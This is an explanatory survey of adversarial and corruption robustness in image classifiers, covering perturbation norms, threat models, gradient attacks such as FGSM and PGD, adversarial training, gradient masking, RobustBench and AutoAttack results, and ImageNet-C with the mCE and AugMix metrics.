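# Adversarial and corruption robustness of neural networks, and metrics for judging model safety before deployment

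## What robustness means and how it is measured

Robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when its inputs change in ways that should not affect the answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "dog" or "stop sign" to a photograph. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a stop sign. It might then output "speed limit" if the sign is photographed again in fog, or if someone adds a pattern to the original photograph that is too faint for a person to notice. A person would still see a stop sign in both cases. Fog occurs naturally and would make the picture harder for any classifier, whereas an attacker designed the pattern to fool this particular one.

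Both failures are called poor robustness. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, define the term broadly to include unfamiliar data, noise, errors and deliberate attacks. It is often used more narrowly. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, observed that many researchers had come to use "robustness" only for resistance to attack. A claim that a model is robust is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which changes the model's makers had in mind and how they arrived at the score.

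### Classifiers, loss and test accuracy

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns a label f(x). For a greyscale image, x is a list of brightness values, one per pixel, usually from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The last step of a neural network classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each possible class, and these numbers add up to 1 (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). One can treat them as probabilities, and the label is the class with the largest number.

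The loss is a penalty for a poor answer. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label y, which is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over a set of labelled examples. The loss is more practical to work with than a count of errors because it changes smoothly, while the predicted label changes abruptly. Training relies on this smoothness, and many attacks use it to raise the loss instead.

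Test accuracy is the share of correct labels on n labelled examples that played no part in training:

test accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

Here 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Treating this figure as a forecast assumes that the test examples are independent draws from the same source as the inputs the classifier will receive in use. MNIST, for example, is a standard collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. Mu and Lim (2025) remark in *Get Global Guarantees* that to call it unbiased, one might as well define its source as the handwriting of American employees and high school students, rather than handwriting in general. Test accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of how well the classifier will read digits from people who form a 7 differently. A difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use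 is called a distribution shift, and fog is one example.

### The size of a change

A perturbation is a change to an input that should not change the correct answer. For an image, the perturbation δ is a list of numbers added to the pixel values, and researchers measure its size with a norm. If the brightness values of a three-pixel image change from (0.50, 0.20, 0.90) to (0.53, 0.16, 0.90), the perturbation is (+0.03, −0.04, 0).

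- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, here 0.04.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, here √(0.03² + 0.04² + 0²) = 0.05.

The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the size of the largest perturbation the test allows. With an L-infinity budget of 0.04, every pixel may move by up to 0.04, so the perturbation above just fits. Shifting all three pixels by 0.04 also fits, but this change has an L2 norm of about 0.07, which would exceed an L2 budget of 0.05. Moving only one pixel, by 0.05, fits that L2 budget but exceeds the L-infinity one. The gap between the two norms widens with the size of the image. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers, and changing each by 0.04 gives an L2 norm of about 15.5. A value of ε is therefore meaningless without its norm. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum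 learning algorithms* (2026) adds that the choice of distance can alter a model's measured behaviour as well as its score.

Neither norm matches human eyesight, and Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance measure does so perfectly. Nobody would notice a photograph shifted one pixel to the left, but the shift can replace bright pixels with dark ones along sharp edges, so the L-infinity norm of the change can come close to 1. Norms are popular because they are exact and easy to compute with.

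### The threat model

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed within the budget so that the model gets it wrong. A threat model specifies more than the budget: it covers which perturbations count and what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) groups these details into goals, capabilities and knowledge.

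The attacker's goal may be any wrong label or one particular wrong label. In malware detection, defenders may care only about harmful programs that pass as harmless. For images, the attacker's capabilities are usually defined by a norm and a limit ε on the size of the change. In malware, the change need not be small, and the attacker may rewrite as much of the program as he likes provided it still does its damage. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the model, from black-box attackers, who know next to nothing and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall between the two. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume the attacker has full knowledge, following an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A model that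 withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a less informed one, but the reverse does not hold.

They argue that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, any classifier "fails" if the attacker may swap a picture of a dog for a picture of a cat. They also acknowledge that norm budgets match real threats poorly. A model that resists small norm-bounded changes may still fail against realistic attacks, but they judge that a model that fails on the small changes will almost certainly fail on the realistic ones too. If they are right, a bad score is stronger evidence about realistic attacks than a good one.

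For corruption robustness, a list of common corruptions, each at a stated severity, takes the place of the threat model. Common corruptions are degradations such as noise, blur, fog or compression that arise without an attacker, so there are no attacker goals or knowledge to specify.

### Worst case, average case and most cases

Most published robustness scores use one of three definitions. Each concerns whether a model still predicts the correct label y after a change to an input x, where x comes from the same source as the test data. The definitions differ in how many of the possible changes the model must classify correctly.

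**Adversarial robustness** requires a correct answer under every perturbation in the budget:

P( f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε )

A score of 90% means that nine inputs in ten have no adversarial example within the budget. Each of the others either has at least one or was misclassified before it was altered, which counts as a failure because a perturbation of zero is also within the budget. A single bad perturbation is enough to fail an image, and there are many possible perturbations. Mu and Lim put the number of neighbours of one small MNIST image at more than 10²⁰⁰.

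Carlini and colleagues express the same idea in terms of loss, as the average over inputs of the highest loss that any perturbation in the budget can cause. They also give an alternative without a fixed budget, the average distance to the nearest adversarial example. The version in Hendrycks and Dietterich is min P( f(x + δ) = y ), with the minimum over δ outside the probability. Taken literally, this means the attacker must pick one pattern and add it to every image. The version above lets the attacker tailor a new pattern to each image, which is a harder test for the classifier.

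**Corruption accuracy** is an average over a fixed list C of corruptions and severities:

average over c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y )

Here c(x) is the image after corruption c, say fog of medium thickness. A score of 90% means that the classifier labels nine in ten corrupted images correctly over the whole list of corruptions. Its accuracy in fog alone can be much lower. With ten equally weighted corruptions, a classifier that labels every image correctly under nine of them and none correctly in fog still scores 90%.

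**Probabilistic robustness** replaces "every" with "how often". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define it first for a single image:

PR(x) = P( f(x + δ) = y ), with δ drawn at random from a stated distribution

The distribution might give equal weight to every perturbation in the budget. If PR(x) is 90%, one random perturbation in ten produces an error on that image. A model's overall score is usually calculated in one of two ways. The first is the mean of PR(x) across images. A mean of 90% can occur when each image is misclassified under a tenth of perturbations, or when a tenth of the images are misclassified under every perturbation and the rest under none. The second is the share of images for which PR(x) is at least 1 − ρ, where ρ (rho) is a tolerance. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) describes this as robustness to most perturbations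 rather than to all. If ρ is 1%, a score of 90% means that for 90% of images, the model answers correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations.

Probabilistic and adversarial scores can be hard to compare because they may use different denominators. Zhang and colleagues compute both probabilistic scores only over images that the classifier labels correctly before any change, because they do not count consistent errors as robustness, but they compute adversarial scores over all test images. For a classifier with 80% test accuracy, a thresholded probabilistic score of 90% therefore corresponds to 72% of the test set. If the same classifier has an adversarial score of 60%, the gap between the scores appears to be 30 points but is only 12 points as a share of the whole test set. The formula in Robey and colleagues covers all inputs.

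If a model classifies an image correctly under every perturbation in the budget, then PR(x) is 100% for any distribution within the budget. The converse fails because adversarial examples can occupy so small a part of the allowed region that random draws almost never land on them. Neither kind of robustness implies robustness to fog, which usually changes many pixels by far more than a typical ε.

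All three formulas compare the new answer with the original correct label, y. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* calls this the corrupted-instance version and lists two others. Prediction-change robustness compares the new answer with the model's earlier answer, so a switch from wrong to right counts as a failure. Error-region robustness compares the new answer with the correct label of the altered input. The corrupted-instance and error-region versions agree as long as the alteration doesn't change the correct label, but they can differ when, for example, fog is so thick that no sign is visible.

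### Four kinds of number

Nobody can directly observe the quantities the formulas describe. Each figure in a published table is one of four kinds, which are easy to confuse because all four are percentages.

If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 foggy test images correctly, its observed pass rate on those images is 90%. This figure has no uncertainty if the model always gives the same answer to the same input.

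A statistical estimate uses the same count to infer accuracy on images outside the test. If the 1,000 images are a random sample, the usual 95% interval runs from about 88% to 92%. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, on testing language models, similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance over the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy need wider error bars because the choice of questions is partly random. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without a clear difference on the wider population. Error bars do not correct for sampling from the wrong population.

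Random sampling is good for estimating average behavior but poor at finding worst cases. If 1,000 random perturbations of an image produce no error, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such perturbations would cause one. That is a reasonable estimate of PR(x), but an adversarial example could easily still exist. Carlini and colleagues give the more extreme example of a system that fails once in a billion tries, where a million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

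Carlini and Wagner describe two ways to evaluate worst-case robustness. Evaluators can construct attacks, which give an upper bound on robustness, or try to prove a lower bound. Suppose that an attack, meaning a search for adversarial examples, leaves the classifier correct on 600 of 1,000 test images. The robust accuracy of 60% is an upper limit, because the other 400 images have certainly failed and some of the 600 may have adversarial examples that the search missed. Mu and Lim add that the result depends on how well the attack suits the model, so a ranking of models by robust accuracy may not match their true ranking.

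A proof gives a lower limit on adversarial robustness. If a mathematical argument rules out any adversarial example within the budget for 450 of the 1,000 images, and the classifier labels those images correctly, the certified accuracy is 45%. No future attack within that budget can reduce it. For the other 550 images, the absence of a proof does not show whether the classifier is robust. The true adversarial robustness on this test set lies between 45% and 60%, and Mu and Lim note that in practice the gap between the two limits often stays large. Both limits apply only to these 1,000 images, and extending either to new images again requires the sampling assumption and an error bar.

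### From a number to a pre-deployment metric

NIST divides the life of a classifier into a training stage and a deployment stage, in which the model labels new, unlabelled data. Errors in use can therefore go unnoticed, which is a large part of why figures from before release matter so much. A pre-deployment metric is any such figure that someone offers as evidence about behaviour after release. The figure is calculated in the same way as before, but whoever offers it also claims that the test relates in the right way to the system's operational profile, the distribution of inputs and conditions it will meet in use.

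For corruption accuracy, this claim is largely that the weights match how often each corruption occurs in the real world. Hendrycks and Dietterich define the average by those frequencies, which a benchmark with equal weights can only approximate. If the classifier that scored 90% by failing only in fog is used on a coastal road where three pictures in ten are foggy, it will be right at most 70% of the time. For a statistical estimate, the claim is that the sample came from the population the system will serve. For robust accuracy, it is that real attackers will keep to the threat model and will do no better than the attack in the test, which is a strong assumption. Certified accuracy removes the need to assume that attackers will do no better than the tested attack, but they must still keep to the threat model. A proof for an L-infinity budget of 0.04 still holds on the day of release, but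 it does not cover an attacker who sticks black tape on the object being photographed.

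## Robustness to the worst small change

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an accurate image classifier fail by altering pixels so slightly that people saw no difference. They coined the term "adversarial example" for these altered images. The following year Goodfellow and colleagues published a method that produces an adversarial example in a single step. It required little enough computation to run on millions of images, and researchers later used similar attacks to measure robustness and to train more robust networks.

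### How gradient attacks work

Training calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker can do the same calculation for the pixels and change them to raise the loss. The gradient, written ∇ₓL, is the list of these slopes, one per pixel.

The one-step attack, known as the fast gradient sign method, uses only the sign of each slope:

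x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The attack moves every pixel by the full L-infinity budget, brightening it if that raises the loss and darkening it if that does. For example, if a three-pixel image is (0.50, 0.20, 0.90), the budget is 0.04, and the gradient of the loss is (2.0, −0.5, 0.1), then the gradient's signs are (+1, −1, +1) and the attacked image is (0.54, 0.16, 0.94). If the gradient stays constant between the two images, the loss rises by 0.04 × (2.0 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.104.

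The third pixel adds very little to that total, but the attacker moves it anyway because the L-infinity norm limits each pixel separately. In a large image these small contributions add up. If the average slope across the 150,000 values of a 224-by-224 colour picture is only 0.001 in size, and every value moves by 4/255, or about 0.016, the loss rises by about 2.4. That is enough to cut the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to below 0.1. (Budgets usually appear as fractions of 255 because image files store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255.)

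In a real network the slopes change as the pixels move. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, give the update as

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(x⁽ᵗ⁾), y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is projection, which moves any pixel outside the budget or the valid range [0, 1] to the nearest allowed value.

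With α = 0.02, the first step takes the same image to (0.52, 0.18, 0.92). Suppose the slope for the second pixel then turns positive, so that all three signs are +1 and stay that way. The second step gives (0.54, 0.20, 0.94). The third would give (0.56, 0.22, 0.96), but the first and last pixels would then be 0.06 from where they began, so projection puts them back at 0.54 and 0.94. After a fourth step the image is (0.54, 0.24, 0.94). The one-step attack pushed the second pixel down to 0.16, the wrong end of its range. Attackers often repeat PGD from several random starting points because a search from one point can get stuck at a low local maximum.

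### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training means training on perturbations chosen to raise the model's loss. Huang and colleagues write it, following a 2018 paper by Madry and colleagues, as one problem nested inside another:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over x′ᵢ of L(f_θ(x′ᵢ), yᵢ) ], where ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The symbol θ stands for the network's weights. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the most damaging change to image i within the budget, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by finding weights that keep this damage small.

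No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate the solution with PGD. Huang and colleagues do this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck", using ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. The computer attacks a batch of images, calculates the loss on the attacked versions and adjusts the weights to lower it. It must then compute new attacks for the next batch because the weights have changed. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so training with ten steps takes roughly eleven times as much computation.

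Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered images. TRADES, a variant that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, makes the exchange adjustable by splitting the loss in two:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + β · max over x′ᵢ of D(f_θ(xᵢ), f_θ(x′ᵢ)) ]

In this formula, f_θ gives the list of class probabilities, and D measures how far apart two lists are. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second penalizes any change in the prediction under attack, whether or not the original prediction was right. Setting β to zero gives ordinary training, and a larger β makes predictions more stable but lowers clean accuracy.

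RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same attacks, lists both methods on CIFAR-10 with the same network design. Madry and colleagues' model has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy, compared with 84.92% and 53.08% for TRADES. TRADES therefore has about two points less clean accuracy and about nine points more robust accuracy, although some of the difference may come from other details of training.

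Both methods are prone to robust overfitting. As training continues, loss on the training images keeps falling and clean accuracy on test images holds steady, but robust accuracy on test images declines. Huang and colleagues consider the most effective remedy so far to be training on many synthetic images from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In their comparison, one network design has 63.35% robust accuracy with 1 million synthetic images and 67.31% with 20 million and longer training.

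### Weak attacks and masked gradients

A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is, because robust accuracy also counts images whose adversarial examples the attack missed. In a small example from the RobustBench documentation, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, a model classifies 29 of 50 images (58%) correctly under PGD, but only 26 (52%) under two stronger versions of PGD with the same budget.

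The error can be much larger if the defence spoils the gradient. Suppose a program rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before the network receives it. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But the network is as fragile as before. An attacker can leave out the rounding when calculating the gradient, then push pixels that lie near a rounding threshold over it. Hiding the gradients that attacks rely on without removing the adversarial examples is called gradient masking. Randomness inside a model can also mask gradients, because each calculation gives a different result.

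Gradient masking misled the designers of many early defences. Talluri (2026) recounts in *AUTO-ART* how Athalye and colleagues broke seven of the defences presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018. A later case on RobustBench is k-Winners-Take-All, a defence from 2020. It keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the output jumps as the input changes. Its robust accuracy was 18.50% under RobustBench's standard attack and 7.40% under a more persistent one. A related model with the same defence kept only 0.16% under an attack that evaluators designed specifically for k-Winners-Take-All.

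That standard attack is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020 so that scores would no longer depend on how well defenders had tuned their own attacks. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. The third searches for the nearest point where the label changes. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that make the answer worse. It needs no gradients, so masking them does not stop it. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published defences this way, and according to Talluri they measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than ten points.

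A fixed test can make a defence look more robust than it is, because the defence happens to suit the test or its designers tuned it to. Evaluators therefore also use adaptive attacks, each designed for a particular defence. These take time and differ from model to model, so they are a poor basis for a ranking. RobustBench uses AutoAttack to make models comparable, but also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks and ranks each model by the lowest score anyone has obtained. Models must generally have usable gradients to be listed, must not be random and must not run an optimization loop to reach an answer.

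The invitation has already changed the rankings. MeanSparse is an addition to a finished network that suppresses small variations in its internal values. On CIFAR-10, the leading model scored 73.71% under AutoAttack without MeanSparse and 75.28% with it. Evaluators then repeated the attack, using a smooth approximation of the MeanSparse step to calculate gradients. The second score fell to 73.10%, slightly below the model without MeanSparse, so the whole gain had come from the weakness of the first attack. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, where MeanSparse raised the score from 42.67% to 44.78% and the better attack reduced it to 42.25%.

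Researchers will probably find better attacks than AutoAttack. Talluri cites one that beat it on 16 of 20 defended models, and a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which TRADES itself masked gradients at certain training settings. Even the best known scores may therefore fall further.

### Where the leaderboards stand

The CIFAR figures in this table come from April 2026 copies of RobustBench's undated pages. The figures for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, come from RobustBench's list of downloadable models, which is also undated and leaves out some leaderboard entries. All the budgets are measured in the L-infinity norm.

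| Test | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Leader | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Leader | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Leader | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.0% |

An undefended network that classifies 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly gets none right after the attack. The best defended network keeps about four in five of its correct answers. On CIFAR-100, the top network on RobustBench keeps fewer than three in five. The attack budget for ImageNet is half that for CIFAR-100, so the two rows are not comparable and do not show that ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, is easier.

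Progress on CIFAR-10 was fast and then slowed. Robust accuracy rose from 44.04% for the 2018 model to 65.87% for a 2020 model and 73.71% for the current leader, a 2024 model that used an additional 300 million synthetic images. In 2026 Huang and colleagues reached 72.03% by training the classifier's internal representation of each image to resemble that of a diffusion model. Their clean accuracy of 95.13% is about 1.5 percentage points higher than the leader's.

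The ImageNet row probably understates the state of the art. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a model that was trained on a very large set of web images and beat the previous L-infinity record by 11.4 points. That suggests a robust accuracy of roughly 70%, but the model is not in RobustBench's downloadable list.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robustness usually report a model's clean and robust accuracy, but seldom the accuracy the network would have had without adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) makes this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points, between the robust models and three kinds of "vanilla" (ordinarily trained) model.

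| Test | Best vanilla model | Same or similar design | Same design only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The first column is the relevant one for a company that could otherwise deploy the best available classifier. It overstates the effect of adversarial training, because the best vanilla models also have newer designs and in some cases far more training data. Matching models by design removes part of this difference, but Bunzel found an exact match for only 90 models. For another 94 he used the published accuracy of a related network, and two had no match. On CIFAR-100 only ten of the 38 models have an exact match, so the estimate of 14 points rests on little data. The matched figures are still only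 a rough measure of what adversarial training does by itself, because they come from different laboratories with different training recipes, and some of the robust models had extra data too.

Averages over every model since 2018 also overstate how much clean accuracy robust models now give up. The ten CIFAR-10 models with the highest L-infinity scores trail the best vanilla model by 5.9 points on average, about half the figure for the whole group. Bunzel ranks models by their AutoAttack score alone, so the model he calls the most robust is the MeanSparse model, which has since dropped in the rankings because of a better attack. Its clean accuracy is 93.60%, against 99.50% for the best vanilla model, so it makes about 13 times as many errors on ordinary images.

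Some of this loss of clean accuracy is avoidable. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method, combines the outputs of a robust classifier and a more accurate ordinary one. On CIFAR-100 it has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is eight points higher than the leader's, and its robust accuracy is less than one point lower. Most users would presumably prefer it to the leader, but a leaderboard sorted by robust accuracy ranks it third.

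### Do small budgets resemble real attacks?

All these scores measure robustness to an attacker who can edit every pixel of a digital picture, but only by a few brightness levels. Few real attackers fit that description. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop, rotate, recolour or compress it, and has no reason to stay within 8/255. An attacker targeting a road sign cannot edit individual pixels in a passing car's camera, but can put a large sticker on the sign. Talluri lists reliance on a single norm among the main reasons published robustness figures are misleading.

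A network trained against attacks in one norm can keep much of its protection in another, but still be much less robust than a network trained for that second norm. One CIFAR-10 network, trained against L-infinity attacks with 50 million synthetic images, has 70.69% robust accuracy at its own budget of 8/255. Under an L2 budget of 0.5 it has 69.78%, according to Huang and colleagues. Croce and colleagues report 84.97% on that L2 test for a network of the same design trained against L2 attacks, which is about 15 points higher.

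The gap grows when the attacker can choose among very different methods. Talluri describes MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could pick the worst attack for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing. Accuracy can fall this low because the attacker steers the model towards wrong answers, while a random guess is sometimes right.

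The usual reply is that small norm budgets are a minimum test, since a model that fails on tiny changes will probably fail on realistic ones too. It is convincing where attackers control the digital file, since anyone who can rewrite a picture freely can also change its pixels by a few levels. It is weaker for the road sign, where the attacker lacks the fine control that the test assumes. A buyer can also learn little about robustness to stickers or cropping from a good score, such as a robust accuracy of 74%. Croce and colleagues instead defend the research on the grounds that norm-bounded robustness has proved useful for other purposes, such as making networks easier to interpret or to adapt to new tasks. That may be a good reason to study it, but it does not make the scores better predictors of how a model will handle real attacks.

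### Gradient alignment as a supplement

In November 2026 Wang, Luo and colleagues proposed structural gradient alignment, a measure of robustness that needs no attack, budget or norm. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* starts from the idea that robust networks tend to be sensitive to pixels along the outlines and other visible structure of a picture, while fragile ones are sensitive to scattered pixels that mean nothing to a person. The method tests how well a network's sensitivity matches the picture's structure.

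The procedure takes one image and calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, using the model's own answer as the label. It keeps only the signs of the gradient and turns them into a greyscale picture. It then applies the same edge detector to this picture and the original image, and scores the similarity of the two resulting maps of edge pixels. One similarity measure is twice the number of shared edge pixels divided by the total number in both maps. If each map has 1,000 edge pixels and they share 600, the score is 0.6. The model's final score is the average over a handful of images, which can be unlabelled and don't have to resemble the model's usual inputs.

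Wang and colleagues applied this measure to 38 systems, including image classifiers and models that answer questions about pictures. They used ten photographs of faces or places at a time and compared the resulting rankings with those from a 50-step PGD attack. On average, the two methods put 83.72% of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. The best alternative measure scored about nine points lower. Ranking 14 classifiers took 18 seconds, while testing one large model on 1,000 images with AutoAttack took 5.4 hours. Shuffling the positions of the slopes while keeping their values reduced agreement to 62%, which is good evidence that the spatial pattern matters.

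Agreement varied widely between groups, from about 96% for classifiers tested with L2 attacks to 87% for those tested with L-infinity attacks, 78% for models that link images with text and 73% for the question-answering models. The L2 group was probably easy to rank because 12 of its 13 networks differ mainly in how strongly they were trained to resist attack. Those 12 come from a single study that trained three designs at four budgets each. The question-answering group has only five models, which make ten pairs.

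Almost all of the 38 systems had adversarial training, so the results are weak evidence about other defences. A defence that masks gradients might distort the alignment score too, because the score is computed from the gradient. The method also has 4,608 possible settings, and the choice affects how well the score agrees with the PGD ranking. The settings that best fitted that ranking would have given 97.82% agreement, but an evaluator could find them only by running the attacks first.

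Wang and colleagues want the measure to capture something that attack accuracy misses, since nobody can anticipate every future attack. Their evidence cannot show that it does, because they judge the measure only by its agreement with attack accuracy. In the one persistent disagreement they examine, a model ranks first of seven under PGD but usually fifth by alignment. PGD may overrate the model or alignment may underrate it, and they report no third test to settle which. They also leave open the theoretical link between alignment and robustness, and they limit their claims to rankings within a group of comparable models. For now the measure is a quick way to decide which models to attack first, but it does not provide a model's robust accuracy or a bound on what an attacker could achieve.

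## Robustness to everyday corruptions

Weather, poor light and cheap cameras degrade far more photographs than attackers do. In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C, which became the standard test of image classifiers' robustness to such degradation.

### ImageNet-C

They began with ImageNet's validation images, which are labelled photographs kept out of training, and wrote programs that apply 15 types of corruption:

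- Noise: Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the graininess of light itself) and impulse noise (from faulty bits).
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruption types has five severity levels, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions. These range from barely noticeable changes to ones that almost completely obscure the object. CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent test for the small images in CIFAR-10.

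Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these 15 corruptions because the test is meant to measure how a network handles corruptions it has not seen. They supply four others for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

Corruption accuracy gives all 75 versions equal weight, although some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, an early deep network from 2012, mislabels 88.6% of images with Gaussian noise and 56.5% of those with altered brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's errors on each corruption by AlexNet's:

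CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

E(s, c) is the error rate on corruption c at severity s, and the sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions, and lower is better. AlexNet has an mCE of 100% by definition, and a network with half AlexNet's error rate on every corruption would have an mCE of 50%.

A network can have a low mCE simply because it is accurate on all images, corrupted or not. The relative version subtracts the clean error first, so that only the decline counts:

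Relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

The two scores can rank a pair of models differently. This example uses AlexNet's real error rates, two invented models (A and B), and only two corruptions.

| Network | Clean error | Error in fog | Error with altered brightness | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 81.9% | 56.5% | 100% | 100% |
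| Model A (invented) | 20% | 60% | 35% | 67.6% | 109.8% |
| Model B (invented) | 40% | 65% | 50% | 83.9% | 71.0% |

For fog, model A's corruption error is 60 / 81.9 = 73.3%, and its relative corruption error is (60 − 20) / (81.9 − 43.5) = 104.2%. Model A has the better mCE, but model B has the better relative mCE. A is the better choice because it makes fewer errors in all three conditions. B loses less accuracy under corruption partly because it had less to lose. A network that mislabels every image, clean or corrupted, would have a perfect relative mCE of zero. The relative score is more useful to researchers who want to know whether progress on corrupted images comes from anything besides better overall accuracy.

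Dividing by AlexNet's errors also changes how much each corruption counts. One extra error per hundred images raises mCE about 1.6 times as much under altered brightness as under Gaussian noise, and raises relative mCE about 3.5 times as much. These weights depend on AlexNet's error rates, not on how often each corruption occurs in practice.

From AlexNet to the much deeper ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE fell from 100% to 76.7%, but relative mCE rose slightly, from 100% to 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness had barely changed and that better clean accuracy explained most of the drop in mCE. This result may partly reflect AlexNet's high clean error, which limits how much corruption can add. Its error rate can rise by at most 56.5 points, and under Gaussian noise it rises by 45.1.

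Some other networks in the same study did improve. ResNeXt-50's clean error is only one point lower than ResNet-50's, but its mCE is 68.2% and its relative mCE is 88.6%. The larger ResNeXt-101 has a relative mCE of 80.1%. But *Larger is not Better* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, found that networks with more than 100 million weights gained very little robustness for the extra computation.

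### AugMix and the overlap problem

Most of the later gains on these tests came from data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the data. The best-known method is AugMix. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, create each altered copy in three steps:

1. Apply a chain of one to three random operations to the picture, such as rotating it or reducing its number of colours.
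2. Do this three times, starting from the original each time, and average the three results with random weights.
3. Blend that average with the original in a random proportion.

Blending keeps the picture recognizable, whereas a long chain of operations soon wrecks it. The trainer makes two such copies of each picture and minimizes

L(p, y) + λ · JS(p; p₁; p₂)

Here p, p₁ and p₂ are the network's class probabilities for the original and the two copies, and λ sets the weight of the second term. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average distance of the three lists of probabilities from their mean, so it is zero when all three are the same. Like the second term in TRADES, this term penalizes predictions that change when the picture is altered, but AugMix alters the picture at random instead of searching for the most damaging change.

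AugMix reduced the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 80.6% to 68.4%. Clean error also fell, from 23.9% to 22.4%, whereas adversarial training usually raises it. (Hendrycks and Dietterich had reported an mCE of 76.7% for the same architecture with the same clean error, so a difference of a few points between papers may mean little.) On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix reduced another network's average error from 26.9% to 11.2%. Most of that gain came from random chains of operations, which brought the error down to 17.0% without blending or a consistency penalty.

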